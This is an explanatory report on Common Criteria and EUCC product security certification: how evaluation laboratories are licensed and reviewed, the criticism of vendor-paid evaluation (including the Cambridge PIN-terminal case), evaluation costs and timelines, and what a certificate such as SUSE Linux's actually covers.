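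The Board accepts that evaluators at the lower levels may be unable to describe the steps of their search before they begin. It also says that noticing a weakness during other work depends on the evaluator's experience and is not reproducible. Detailed test records let a second evaluator repeat the first one's attack, but they do not ensure that the second would have thought of it. AVA_VAN.4 requires a method in advance, which ensures that the evaluator goes through all the evidence, but two people can read the same source code and only one may notice the mistake.

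The depth of the search therefore depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, in a laboratory that the vendor chose and pays. A deeper search can still miss flaws, and researchers later found a serious one in chips whose evaluation had covered attackers of High potential. Evaluators can also overlook simple attacks. Patel recalls a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by making a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to a line that carried data inside the device. He thinks the evaluation missed this attack because nobody had thought of anything so cheap.

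## Choosing, paying and supervising the laboratory

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, which gives the laboratory a conflict of interest. The governments behind the schemes try to limit this conflict by deciding which laboratories may do evaluations and by reviewing their verdicts.

### How a laboratory qualifies

A laboratory first needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. A national accreditation body checks that the laboratory has a working quality system and competent staff. Because the standard covers almost every kind of testing, ISO (2021) published a supplement on the competence of Common Criteria laboratories, and ENISA issues its own interpretation for the EUCC.

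In 2022 European Accreditation, the accreditation bodies' association, concluded that ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, would suit the laboratories' work better than ISO/IEC 17025. It accepted 17025 anyway because laboratories had worked under it for many years. In April 2026 it held a workshop with ENISA because national bodies still needed a common approach to accrediting EUCC laboratories.

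The laboratory then needs a licence or approval from a certification body. TrustCB, a private body in the Netherlands, sets four conditions: a suitable quality system, evaluators who have passed a recognised course, secure handling of vendors' samples and documents, and a successful trial evaluation. A laboratory that meets the first three gets a provisional licence with no time limit and does its trial on a real project. For EUCC work, TrustCB lists two fully licensed laboratories and five provisional ones. Each laboratory pays a yearly fee and must pass a yearly audit, and TrustCB can revoke its licence if the laboratory does not fix problems in time. The fees give TrustCB a reason to keep its laboratories, though a careless laboratory could damage TrustCB's reputation. In Canada, a government agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, runs the programme and acts as its certification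 body, according to the agency's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories*.

The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and a laboratory needs further authorisation from a national cybersecurity authority to work at the "high" level. In the consolidated text of the scheme's regulation, the European Commission (2025) requires the laboratory to show that it can test a product against skilled, well-resourced attackers. For specialised products such as smart cards, its evaluators must be able to act as an attacker of Moderate or High potential. The authority interviews staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation, unless it can reuse evidence from an earlier authorisation. It also specifies which product categories the laboratory may evaluate. The laboratory does not need another pilot to renew its authorisation.

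EU law also prohibits these laboratories from doing work that conflicts with their independence, particularly consultancy (Cybersecurity Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). European Accreditation (2024) applies the independence criteria to the product under evaluation. A laboratory whose own company makes, sells or uses similar products may still do the work, but it must tell its clients. This matters because the industry is small. For example, Thales co-sponsored the current smart-card chip profile and has a subsidiary on TrustCB's list of laboratories. These rules cover a laboratory's other business, but the vendor can still choose and pay the laboratory.

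### Who reviews the verdicts

The laboratory sends its evaluation technical report to the certification body. Patel writes that the evaluator needs network captures and screenshots tied to each test and its exact software build and settings, so that a sceptical reviewer can reconstruct what happened. Some results are hard to document this way. If an evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the capture shows that the device closed the connection but not why, so the reviewer has to rely on the evaluator's notes. A reviewer who works from records can spot a poorly documented test, but is much less likely to notice an attack that nobody tried.

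Under the EUCC, supervision continues after a certificate is issued. Each year the national authority must sample at least 4% of certificates, chosen by risk. The certification body that issued a sampled certificate carries out any additional review, with help from the laboratory that did the evaluation, so the people who approved the product are the first to review it again. The authority can also investigate itself. If a laboratory has broken the rules, the authority must identify the affected certificates and can ask a different laboratory to repeat the work.

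Certification bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level also assess one another, at least every five years and normally on site. For specialised products, the visiting team also goes to the laboratories and interviews evaluators about attack methods. If a certification body does not fix the problems found, a group representing the national authorities can publish a negative opinion together with the team's report. A country outside the EU that wants recognition at this level must agree to an equivalent mechanism.

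The European Commission requires a laboratory evaluating a Protection Profile to decide whether the profile is "complete, consistent, technically sound and effective" for its intended use. This goes beyond the four work units on the security problem definition, none of which requires a check for missing threats. However, the Commission refers evaluators to the ordinary standards for their method, so they have to work out for themselves how to judge completeness. A public body must certify the profile, or a national authority must approve a private certifier for that particular profile.

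### The case against vendor payment

The US government originally did the evaluations itself. Under the Orange Book, the National Security Agency examined products that would hold classified information, so the evaluator worked for the side that would suffer from a leak. A vendor needed a government sponsor, and an evaluation often took two or three years, by which time the product lagged behind the market. The European criteria of 1990 let commercial laboratories do the lower-level evaluations at the vendor's expense, and the Common Criteria adopted that model.

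Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, call the result a clear conflict of interest, because a vendor will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. If enough vendors choose this way, strict laboratories lose work and the others have a reason to relax their standards, even if nobody is corrupt.

In *Certification and Evaluation*, a 2009 paper for makers and users of industrial control systems, Anderson and Fuloria explain the harm with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who picks at random should offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so most of the cars left are lemons and the price falls towards $1,000.

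A certificate can solve this problem if a good product can get one more cheaply than a bad product can, but a lenient laboratory removes that difference. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, which found that websites with a commercial privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites. Dishonest operators found it cheaper to buy the seal than to clean up their sites.

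A company that runs a system has less reason to protect it if someone else bears the losses when it fails. A certificate can make this worse by giving the company a defence. In Anderson and Fuloria's example of card fraud, banks cited the security of their system when they told customers that they must have been careless or complicit.

They also give two cases of sponsors who shopped for a laboratory. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. To keep objecting, the British government would have had to challenge a laboratory it had licensed, so it let the proposals through. In Iceland, the promoters of a national medical database chose a laboratory with little relevant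 expertise. Their Security Target covered passwords and audit logs but largely avoided the harder problem of people inferring private facts from the answers to permitted queries.

Both cases support the argument, but they are short accounts by critics. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, had already published his own criticism of the Icelandic documents, and he co-wrote all the main papers arguing against vendors paying the laboratory.

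### The PIN terminals

The same Cambridge group documented its best-known case in much more detail. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models of the terminals on which British shoppers typed their card PINs in *Thinking inside the box*. They bought the terminals online for under $20 each.

In a chip-and-PIN payment, the terminal sends the customer's PIN to the card, which checks it, and the card sends the terminal a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. British banks had saved perhaps a dollar a card on 70 million accounts by issuing cards that could not receive an encrypted PIN. Anyone who tapped the line between card and terminal could therefore record both the PIN and the strip data, copy the card and withdraw cash abroad.

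| | Ingenico i3300 | Dione Xtreme |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by | Visa, and APACS, the British banks' trade association | Visa |
| Common Criteria evaluation | By an unnamed laboratory, against a Protection Profile from APACS | None reported |
| Common Criteria certificate | None | None |
| Tap | Bent paperclip, through a compartment in the back | 4 cm needle, through a 0.8 mm hole drilled in the back |

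Visa accepted a terminal if it met any one of four conditions. Defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or fitting a bug that stole PINs had to be detectable, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The APACS profile required the terminal to detect a PIN tap with high probability or respond to it automatically. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of Visa's conditions and that the Ingenico also failed the profile. (Anderson and Fuloria later attributed the $25,000 figure to the profile, but it comes from Visa.)

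The Ingenico terminal had a switch that detected when someone opened the case, a sensor mesh against drilling and a processor sealed in resin. These protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well. But the designers had left a compartment for optional expansion cards, and from there a paperclip could reach the data line through a 1 mm hole in the circuit board. With practice, the researchers could attach the tap in minutes. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a page of questions and answers by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, puts the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds and says the attack also requires some experience of digital design. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

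No certification body reviewed the evaluation of the Ingenico terminal, although Patel calls the device certified. A licensed laboratory evaluated it against the profile and reported to APACS, and APACS itself approved the terminal. In February 2008 the international list of certified products contained no PIN terminals. Patel is also wrong to think that nobody had imagined such a cheap attack. A survey of terminal weaknesses, apparently done mostly in 2005, had already described this class of attack, and it thanks Ingenico's engineers for their help.

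In November 2007, the researchers had sent a draft of their paper to the organisations involved. They asked to see the evaluation reports, and asked whether anyone would withdraw the approvals or discipline the laboratory. Visa downloaded the paper but never acknowledged it. Ingenico did not answer their questions. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred them to APACS, Visa and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national scheme.

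APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. The researchers replied that defendants in two current criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. APACS would not name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it. It withheld the report because the evaluators had worked under non-disclosure agreements, and said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made such reports public. Laboratories' technical reports do stay confidential in the official scheme, but the certification body publishes a summary and names the laboratory, which APACS did not do.

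GCHQ replied that it had no knowledge of the device. It said it would object if someone falsely called a product "Common Criteria certified", but not if they called it "Common Criteria evaluated". Few shopkeepers or judges would notice the difference, and the researchers had seen the banks' expert witnesses rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

The case is therefore weak evidence of how well certification bodies review laboratories, because none reviewed this one. It does show what an anonymous laboratory passed when no certifier was checking its work, and that the official scheme let others use its name. The threat document may also have been at fault. Drimer and colleagues suggest that no cheap, compact terminal could have met the APACS requirement, because a criminal could slide a thin circuit into the card slot and read the signal there, though they had not built such a device.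 If they are right, the laboratory should have failed every terminal submitted to it, which a laboratory paid by vendors would find hard to do.

### How well the safeguards answer the argument

GCHQ's answer to the conflict of interest was the certifier's review. The vendor buys the evaluation, but a certification body decides whether to issue the certificate and helps directly to maintain the quality of each evaluation. This review works well when a laboratory skips required work, because the evidence of that work will be missing. It works less well when the laboratory does everything required but without much imagination. The certifier may also have interests of its own, as the British government did over the tachographs.

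A laboratory that does poor work can in principle lose its licence, but Drimer and colleagues in 2008, Anderson and Fuloria in 2009, and Murdoch and colleagues in 2012 all reported that they knew of no case where this had happened. They suspected that agencies feared undermining confidence in the scheme or driving evaluation work abroad. Any later case would be hard to spot, because TrustCB's page and Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories* list only the laboratories that hold licences now. A laboratory that had lost its licence would be missing, as would one that had closed or never applied. The EUCC rules improve on this for products, since ENISA must publish whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. For laboratories, it must publish only the current lists and the peer assessment reports.

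Concern for its reputation might keep a laboratory honest if it wants repeat business, but its repeat customers are vendors, and what they value may differ from what buyers need. Laboratories do advertise their independence. In a checklist for vendors, atsec (2019) points out that it has no debt and neither develops nor resells anyone's products. However, *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (atsec, 2013), a collection of vendors' comments on choosing a national scheme, includes one vendor's remark that its developers need to remember that the company's end goal is sales. Vendors can also compare national schemes, so certification bodies may face some of the same pressure as laboratories.

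Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. This is the most direct evidence that laboratories differ in strictness and that vendors notice, but it is second-hand and comes from laboratories with an interest in making that complaint. A proper test would give the same product to several laboratories and compare their verdicts. None of the Cambridge papers reports such a test, and confidentiality would make one hard to run using real evaluations.

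Published Security Targets let a buyer see when a vendor has claimed very little, as Jarvis argued in defending the Windows evaluation. They do not show how hard the laboratory tried to break the product. Outsiders can also use them to test a product against its claims, much as the Cambridge group did with the APACS profile.

Profiles with prescribed tests probably do the most to narrow the gap between laboratories, because a vendor gains little from seeking out a lenient laboratory when all of them must run the same tests. The effect is smaller in vulnerability analysis, where a lenient laboratory can save the most time.

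### Changing who pays

To encourage closer scrutiny, Drimer and colleagues proposed a reward for anyone who responsibly reports a vulnerability in an evaluated product on which the public has to rely: $10,000 for each flaw at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body, which regulates the laboratories, would pay the reward, so a careless laboratory would cost it money. It could in turn require a deposit from vendors. Two flaws at EAL4 would cost $200,000, in the same range as many whole evaluations. Somebody would still have to decide whether an attack that the Security Target excludes by assumption earns the reward. For the encrypted USB drive, this would include attacks by malware on the host computer.

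Anderson and Fuloria preferred to put the buyer in charge where the buyer bears the loss. A refinery owner has the expertise to ask questions, is large enough for vendors to listen, and suffers if a saboteur gets into its control system. Shell, for example, had agreed to use its purchasing requirements to push for a private company's security certification. Even competing private certifiers may do useful work for such a customer, because the customer can drop one that misses too much.

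Cardholders have no such power because they do not choose the terminal, and small merchants mostly take what their bank offers. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification for products like these, where people other than the system's owner have to rely on the certificate.

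## Cost, time and paperwork

An evaluation costs a vendor from about $100,000 to several hundred thousand dollars and takes from a few months to two years. Exact prices are hard to find because each vendor negotiates with its laboratory, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a study of the US scheme by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

### Published figures

The few public figures measure different things. In 2004 a NIAP official gave ranges for two assurance levels, based on feedback from laboratories. Daniel Kent, an engineering manager at Cisco, told a reporter for FCW's *GAO* (2006) how long the wait usually was. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) quotes averages from an earlier study of connected devices and reports a price given by a start-up. JISEC (2026) lists the dates of a recent Japanese evaluation.

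| Date | What the figure covers | Cost (US$) | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | EAL2 | 100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | NIAP official |
| 2004 | EAL4 | 300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | NIAP official |
| 2006 | US evaluations generally | Not given | 10–18 months | Kent |
| 2021 | A start-up's database | Over 100,000 | Not given | Sun and colleagues |
| 2022 | Average for a certification | 250,000 | 6–12 months | Sun and colleagues |
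| 2025–26 | A Japanese Protection Profile | Not given | Just under 7 months | JISEC |
| 2026 | Evaluations generally | Hundreds of thousands | Months to years | Patel |

Only the 2004 figures are broken down by level. At the midpoint of each range, EAL4 cost about four times as much as EAL2. The extra money paid for a source code review and tougher attack testing.

The people who run and attend the scheme's conferences think costs are rising. At ICCC (2025), Nurul Asha Binti Jeffridin of CyberSecurity Malaysia, a government agency, gave a talk on the "escalating cost" of compliance in a fragmented certification landscape. In 2026, ICCC advertised a workshop for vendors with the warning "Costs escalate, timelines slip". The figures in the table are too different in kind to show whether prices have risen.

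Vendors and laboratories also disagree about how long an evaluation takes because they measure different periods. GAO found that laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors count from the decision to seek a certificate until they receive it. Laboratory officials said that vendors needed about six months on average to write the documents required before testing could begin. Adding those six months to the NIAP official's 4–6 months for EAL2 gives 10–12 months, which is within Kent's range.

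Products may also have to wait at the end for the certification body. NIAP lost about ten of its reviewers in the 2005 fiscal year, and a new reviewer needed 12 to 24 months of training. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

In Japan, certifying a document alone took 205 days. The Digital Agency applied on 4 August 2025 for certification of a profile for an applet called JPKI, and received it on 25 February 2026. Products that claim the profile will have to meet EAL4 and undergo the strongest vulnerability analysis, but the laboratory had no product to attack in this evaluation. Some of the 205 days were probably spent waiting for replies.

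### Where the money goes

Sun and colleagues divide the cost into the vendor's staff, outside consultants, the laboratory's fee and, in some schemes, a fee to the certification body. The staff cost is the easiest to underestimate because it doesn't appear on an invoice.

Much of the vendor's time goes into documents it would not otherwise have written in that form. The vendor has to write a functional specification, which describes the interfaces through which people and other systems use the security functions, and the evaluator compares it with the Security Target. The vendor must also show that the software the laboratory is testing is the version the certificate will name. Patel reports that vendors often supply a version number but cannot link it to the firmware file they delivered. The laboratory then sends the document back, and it may go through several drafts before it passes.

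Cryptography causes delays that the vendor cannot shorten by working harder. NIAP requires a NIST certificate for every claimed algorithm that NIST has a programme to validate, and it does not accept one that the algorithm's supplier earned on a different processor. The laboratory must also assess the source of the random numbers that the product uses to make its keys. This requires a long run of raw output, often more than a small device can store, and Patel describes evaluators writing scripts to move the data off the device in pieces. If the random number source is inside another company's chip, that company may refuse to explain how it works.

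The laboratory spends its time reading these documents, setting up the product and running the prescribed tests, which can number in the hundreds. If the vendor changes the software partway through, the evaluators may have to repeat weeks of work because their records describe the old version.

The cost of a mistake depends largely on when someone finds it. A missing feature costs far more if the laboratory finds it during testing than if the vendor finds it before signing the contract. Changing the boundary of the evaluated product late is among the most expensive corrections, because the tests, manuals and design documents all depend on it.

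A vendor can also lower the cost of evaluation through design. GAO noted that evaluators may have less to examine if only a few modules perform the security functions. For the encrypted USB drive, that would mean keeping the PIN check, the lock after ten wrong tries and the encryption in one small part of the firmware. GAO also found that vendors raised their costs by including features in the Security Target that agencies might not need.

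### Consultants

Many vendors hire consultants to write the Security Target and the other documents, because the standard's vocabulary takes time to learn and a company may need it only once. One participant in the survey by Sun and colleagues relied on an "outsourced service". Another, whose organisation trains evaluators, wanted a package of completed examples for newcomers to copy. GAO (2006) recommended awareness workshops for vendors and later recorded that the Defense Department had implemented the advice. In 2021 a survey participant was still "unclear on the process to undertake evaluation".

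A good consultant knows which claims a laboratory will question and can save the vendor several rounds of corrections. But the consultant may know the standard better than the product. Patel traces faulty manuals to consultants and technical writers who worked from specifications and never followed their own instructions on a real device. Similar errors occur in Security Targets when someone copies the text for an earlier model and leaves in features the new one lacks.

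Hiring a consultant may also make the next evaluation more expensive. Laboratory officials told GAO that later evaluations can be faster and cheaper when the vendor keeps its documents up to date and already knows the process. If the consultant leaves with that knowledge, the company loses part of the saving.

### Which paperwork finds faults

A document is worth producing if checking it can help tell a good product from a bad one. The setup manual meets this standard because the evaluator has to follow it on a real device. Patel reports that steps are sometimes missing or in the wrong order, and that an evaluator can get into a state that only a factory reset will fix. Evaluators also change a security setting, restart the device and check whether the setting is still in place, which sometimes it isn't. An administrator who followed the same manual would lose that protection at the first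 restart, with no sign that anything was wrong.

The laboratory rejects a functional specification assembled from sales datasheets because it explains what the product is for but not what its interfaces do. The vendor then rewrites it until the evaluator can complete the checks, and may spend weeks on this without learning anything about the product or changing it. The specification can be useful if engineers write it from the product itself. For the USB drive, they would have to list a connector on the circuit board that the factory uses to load firmware, which an attacker might also use. A datasheet would omit the connector because customers never need it.

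The available counts do not separate the two kinds of paperwork. One laboratory told GAO that it had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. If every product has documentation flaws, a buyer cannot use their presence to choose between products. NIAP officials gave more useful evidence, saying that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average and that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product. The NIAP official who gave the 2004 prices also said that vendors had added or extended security features in about 40% of evaluated products.

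These are estimates by people who ran the scheme. NIAP had not collected data on findings and fixes, and blamed non-disclosure agreements between vendors and laboratories for this. A vendor could also remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it, so a resolved finding did not always mean a safer product. However, six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products, a benefit that a count of fixes would not include.

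### What vendors think of the burden

Sun and colleagues surveyed organisations between September and December 2021, recruiting participants through the Common Criteria conference, the users' forum, research paper authors, vendors on the list of certified products and partners of the Australian government's cybersecurity agency. Their abstract gives 258 participants, but the body gives 285 valid responses, 177 of them complete. About 61% of the organisations operated in Australia. Only about 60 people answered the questions about barriers, which went to makers of IT products.

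| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Evaluation takes too long compared with the product's life cycle | 60.66% |
| Evaluation costs too much for the benefit it brings | 54% |
| Missing Protection Profiles make certification difficult | 45.9% |
| Countries do not recognise each other's certificates sufficiently | 45.9% |
| The documentation requirements are prohibitive | 43.33% |

Of the 60 respondents, 26 complained about documentation. More complained about time and money, but some of them may have been complaining about paperwork, since writing documents takes both. About 61% rejected the statement that certification adds no benefit to their products, which means many respondents saw value in the certificate but still disliked the price.

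The sample cannot show how common these views are among vendors, because recruiting through Common Criteria events and lists favours people who already know the scheme, including some who earn a living from it. Companies that gave up after looking at the first page of the standard are probably under-represented. The comments explain better than the percentages why firms stay away. One start-up, for example, put its money into features because its customers were "not that security-focused", and said it could not forecast the extra revenue that would justify the expense of certification.

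### Cheaper evaluations and what they give up

Exact conformance reduces paperwork because the Protection Profile settles most of the Security Target in advance. Sun and colleagues note that evaluating a product against a Protection Profile is relatively inexpensive because the vendor writes fewer documents. NIAP expects a laboratory to finish within about six months of the formal start. But buyers lose the source-code review and deeper vulnerability search of EAL4.

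A deadline also encourages everyone to do the difficult work before the official timing starts. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, requires some of this early work. Its *SCCS Updates* page states that applications submitted after 31 May 2024 must include a preliminary assessment signed by the laboratory and the developer. This should catch unprepared vendors early, but the official duration then leaves out part of the work.

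Fixed-time evaluation limits the evaluator's effort. The best-known example is the CSPN (first-level security certification), run by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The evaluator has 25 person-days, plus ten if the product relies on cryptography, spread over about two months. The vendor supplies the product, its manuals and a short Security Target, but not the full set of design documents that a higher assurance level requires. The European standard EN 17640 (2022) describes the same approach in general terms and lets each scheme set its own number of days. Germany's BSI also has a fixed-time scheme, which one of its certifiers presented at ICCC in 2026.

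If a laboratory charged $1,500 a day, an evaluation limited to 35 days would cost $52,500, about a fifth of the $250,000 average, though that average also includes the vendor's own expenses. The vendor knows the laboratory's bill before work begins, and the evaluators spend more of their time on the product because they have fewer documents to read.

The drawback is that the evaluator stops when the days run out. In the USB example, an evaluator needed three weeks to discover that a wire on one pin of a memory chip disabled the lock. That is 15 working days of a 35-day budget that must also cover installation, testing of the claimed functions, analysis of the encryption and the report. An evaluator who started with the random number generator might run out of time before opening the case. If a complicated product and a simple one get the same number of days, the complicated one is tested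 less thoroughly.

A fixed-time certificate is also worth less abroad, because the CCRA does not cover it. atsec's *The Price to Pay* (2012) argues that when an evaluation falls outside the CCRA, the customer who requires it must bear the whole cost. As a laboratory, atsec has an interest in the matter, but its argument holds for a vendor that needs certificates in several countries.

### Who is kept out

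Certification costs roughly the same however many units the vendor sells. A $250,000 certification adds $2.50 to the cost of each drive if the company sells 100,000, and $250 if it sells 1,000. Large firms with high margins can absorb the cost. Using the public list of certified products, Sun and colleagues found that such firms were more likely to seek certification, particularly if they supplied sensitive government networks. The cost therefore protects established suppliers from small competitors whose products may be just as good.

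Some vendors do not seek certification because no suitable evaluation exists for their products. Survey participants said that software-defined wide area networks had no protection profile, and that they knew of no method for evaluating products that deliver some of their security from the cloud. A maker of building controls and airport systems said the agencies running the scheme had not been interested in its markets.

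Buyers also have fewer products to choose from. Of 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the products on the list were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. Kent warned that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved, and the cost of recertifying after each change makes this worse.

The scheme's defenders reply that without it buyers would pay for the same work many times. If eight governments each required their own $250,000 evaluation, a vendor would spend $2 million to sell to all of them, but with mutual recognition it would spend only $250,000. In 2006 a US certificate up to EAL4 was accepted in 22 countries, which GAO counted as a saving for vendors. Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* makes the same case, but acknowledges that critics say the value does not justify the time and money.

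The strength of this argument depends on which buyers would otherwise repeat the evaluation. Governments that protect classified networks probably would, as several did before the 1990s. Most other buyers lack the expertise and would buy the product unchecked, so for them the certificate adds cost and may add assurance. A start-up with customers in one country pays the full price of certification and gains nothing from its recognition in other countries.

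Mutual recognition has not ended the duplication either. One vendor asked Sun and colleagues why testing against the network device profile could not count towards EAL2, and why a laboratory's validation of a cryptographic module could not count towards the profile. The conference's closing panel in 2026 asked whether mutual recognition was improving.

Survey participants suggested grants, vouchers and two free evaluations per company. Japan has offered tax deductions to businesses that use certified products. A voucher would pay a small vendor's laboratory bill, but the vendor's engineers would still have to spend months on the documents.

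## Reading a certificate and keeping it valid

After a product is certified, the buyer still has to work out what the certificate covers. Zorz (2026) interviewed Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University whose laboratory builds the sec-certs database, for *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. She expects a procurement manager to spend the first hour looking for the exact product and version, the assurance level and the threats behind it, the evaluated configuration, and whatever the vendor declared out of scope. Security Targets are usually no longer than about 100 pages, but someone who doesn't know how the scheme organises its documents may need more than an hour.

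### A Linux server certified in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Germany's BSI certified SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7. atsec's German laboratory evaluated it against NIAP's Protection Profile for general-purpose operating systems, so the threats come from a US document. The 29-page certification report (BSI, 2026) refers readers to the Security Target for the threats.

The certificate covers a more specific version than the product's name indicates. BSI lists three installation images, for different processor types, and ten packages that the customer downloads separately, so a server installed from the image alone is not yet the certified product. BSI also gives each package's build number, including those of the kernel (6.4.0-150700.53.22.1) and OpenSSH, the software for remote logins.

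The evaluated configuration has no graphical interface. The hardware, its firmware and applications belong to the operational environment, so a customer who runs a database on the system has a certificate only for the software underneath it. BSI's example of an acceptable application is a network server that runs without administrator rights and uses a port above 1024. Web servers normally use ports 80 and 443, which Linux by default reserves for privileged programs, so an ordinary public website doesn't fit the example. US reports can make exclusions easier to find. NIAP's *Validation Report Fortinet FortiSwitch v7.6*, for example, has a table headed "Excluded Functionality".

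The buyer of the SUSE system must provide trusted hardware, administrators who are neither careless nor hostile, and users who are neither wilfully negligent nor hostile and who follow the organisation's security policy. These conditions are similar to those in NSA's 1999 profile, which Microsoft used for Windows 2000. A university that gives students accounts on a shared server cannot promise that its users will meet the conditions, and neither can a hosting company that rents accounts to strangers.

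SUSE prescribes the settings in a separate Evaluated Configuration Guide. They are restrictive. For example, BSI's annex on cryptography lists only one encryption method for remote-login sessions, 256-bit AES in one particular mode. If an administrator enables another method so that an old client can connect, the system is no longer in the evaluated configuration. SUSE's guide also names the hardware: a Delta server with an Intel processor, two Gigabyte servers with AMD and ARM processors, and a partition of an IBM z16 mainframe. A company that uses another manufacturer's servers, or runs the system as a virtual machine in a public cloud, is not using a listed platform.

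The evaluators ran about 100 tests from the profile and its supplements on all four platforms, and all gave the expected results. They modified the kernel to check whether the system would detect the change at start-up, and built misbehaving clients and servers to see how it would respond. They did the vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.1, the shallowest of the five levels. BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms.

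Also on 24 February, SUSE announced an EAL4+ certificate for an older release, 15 SP4. A customer who wants EAL4's deeper examination therefore has to run the older release.

### How the configuration becomes so narrow

A server with only ten on/off settings would have 2^10 = 1,024 possible configurations. Running 100 tests on each of four platforms would take 400 test runs for one configuration and 1,024 × 400 = 409,600 for all of them. Real operating systems have far more than ten settings, so the vendor picks one configuration and the laboratory tests that.

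Under exact conformance, a feature that the profile does not mention earns no credit, so the vendor has good reason to switch off whatever it can. That is probably why the SUSE evaluation leaves out the graphical interface. Evaluating a fixed configuration is also honest, because the laboratory can state exactly what it examined. But the vendor chooses the settings to pass the evaluation, and they may disable the features that customers buy the product for.

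### The first patch

SUSE's online update tool is among the ten listed packages, and the certified functions include checking the digital signature on each update. But once a customer uses the tool to install a new kernel, the server no longer runs the certified version.

BSI advises customers to use certified updates where they exist. If there is no certified update, it advises them to ask the vendor to have the new version certified and, in the meantime, to decide as part of their own risk management whether to install it. Patel describes this as a choice between two goods, fixing a known vulnerability and staying on the certified version.

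Installing the patch is usually right, even for a customer who cares about the certificate. If the evaluators had found an easily exploited public flaw during the evaluation, SUSE would have had to fix it before receiving the certificate. A customer who refuses the patch keeps the certified version number, but the server no longer has the resistance to attack that the evaluators checked.

The certificate lasts much longer than the software stays unchanged. BSI set the SUSE certificate to expire on 23 February 2031, five years after issue, and may revoke it sooner, particularly if someone finds an exploitable vulnerability. SUSE must report vulnerabilities to BSI immediately. According to sec-certs, the US certificate for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, a competing product, lasts two years, until February 2027, and a German certificate for a smart-meter gateway runs until February 2033. An expiry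 date limits how long a vendor can advertise an old evaluation, but a buyer in 2030 will learn little from it about the SUSE software then on sale.

Assurance continuity is the process for extending a certificate to a changed product, or for checking an unchanged product against newer attacks. The vendor describes each change and its effect on the evaluated functions, and the certification body decides whether the laboratory must examine the product again. For example, the smart-meter gateway's developer updated third-party components and corrected defects without changing the security functions. BSI recommends a re-assessment about once a year for customers who need current results, but leaves it to the vendor to apply.

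### The EUCC's rules after issue

BSI issued the SUSE certificate under the German national scheme, days before such schemes in the EU had to stop. If a review leads to a replacement certificate, Article 49(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires it to be issued under the EUCC, which has more detailed rules.

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Article 9(2)(e) | Products that the vendor sells as certified must be "strictly identical" to the certified one |
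| Article 12 | A certificate lasts at most five years, unless the national authority approves longer |
| Articles 25–27 | The national authority, the certification body and the vendor all monitor the product; the vendor must also watch for vulnerabilities in known dependencies |
| Articles 28–29 | A vendor that breaks the rules, or whose product no longer conforms, has at most 30 days to respond |
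| Article 30 | The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or a year with extensions, and the vendor must tell purchasers why |
| Articles 33–36 | The vendor must analyse each potential vulnerability and report any likely to affect conformity |

The vulnerability rules use the same attack scores as the original evaluation. For example, the encrypted USB drive discussed earlier is certified at EAL4 and can be attacked by blocking its PIN counter. As long as this attack needs an expert, the weakness is residual, so the drive keeps its certificate and Article 35(7) only requires the vendor to monitor the weakness.

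The weakness is no longer residual once someone starts selling a clip that exploits it. If new firmware can protect the counter, the vendor must propose it and the certification body reviews the certificate. If the fault lies in a separate memory chip that no update can change, Article 35(6) requires the certification body to withdraw the certificate, although owners still have the drives. On withdrawal, Article 39 requires the vendor to register any "publicly known and remediated vulnerability", which does not obviously include a flaw nobody can fix.

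How soon a vendor can send out new firmware depends partly on whether the change counts as minor or major. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme in December 2025, defines minor changes as those that do not harm the assurance behind the certificate and major changes as those that may. For a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report and leaves the certificate as it is. A major change needs a re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. The Commission lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This classification is defensible because a fix alters security code and may introduce another flaw, but it puts the updates that customers need most on the slower route.

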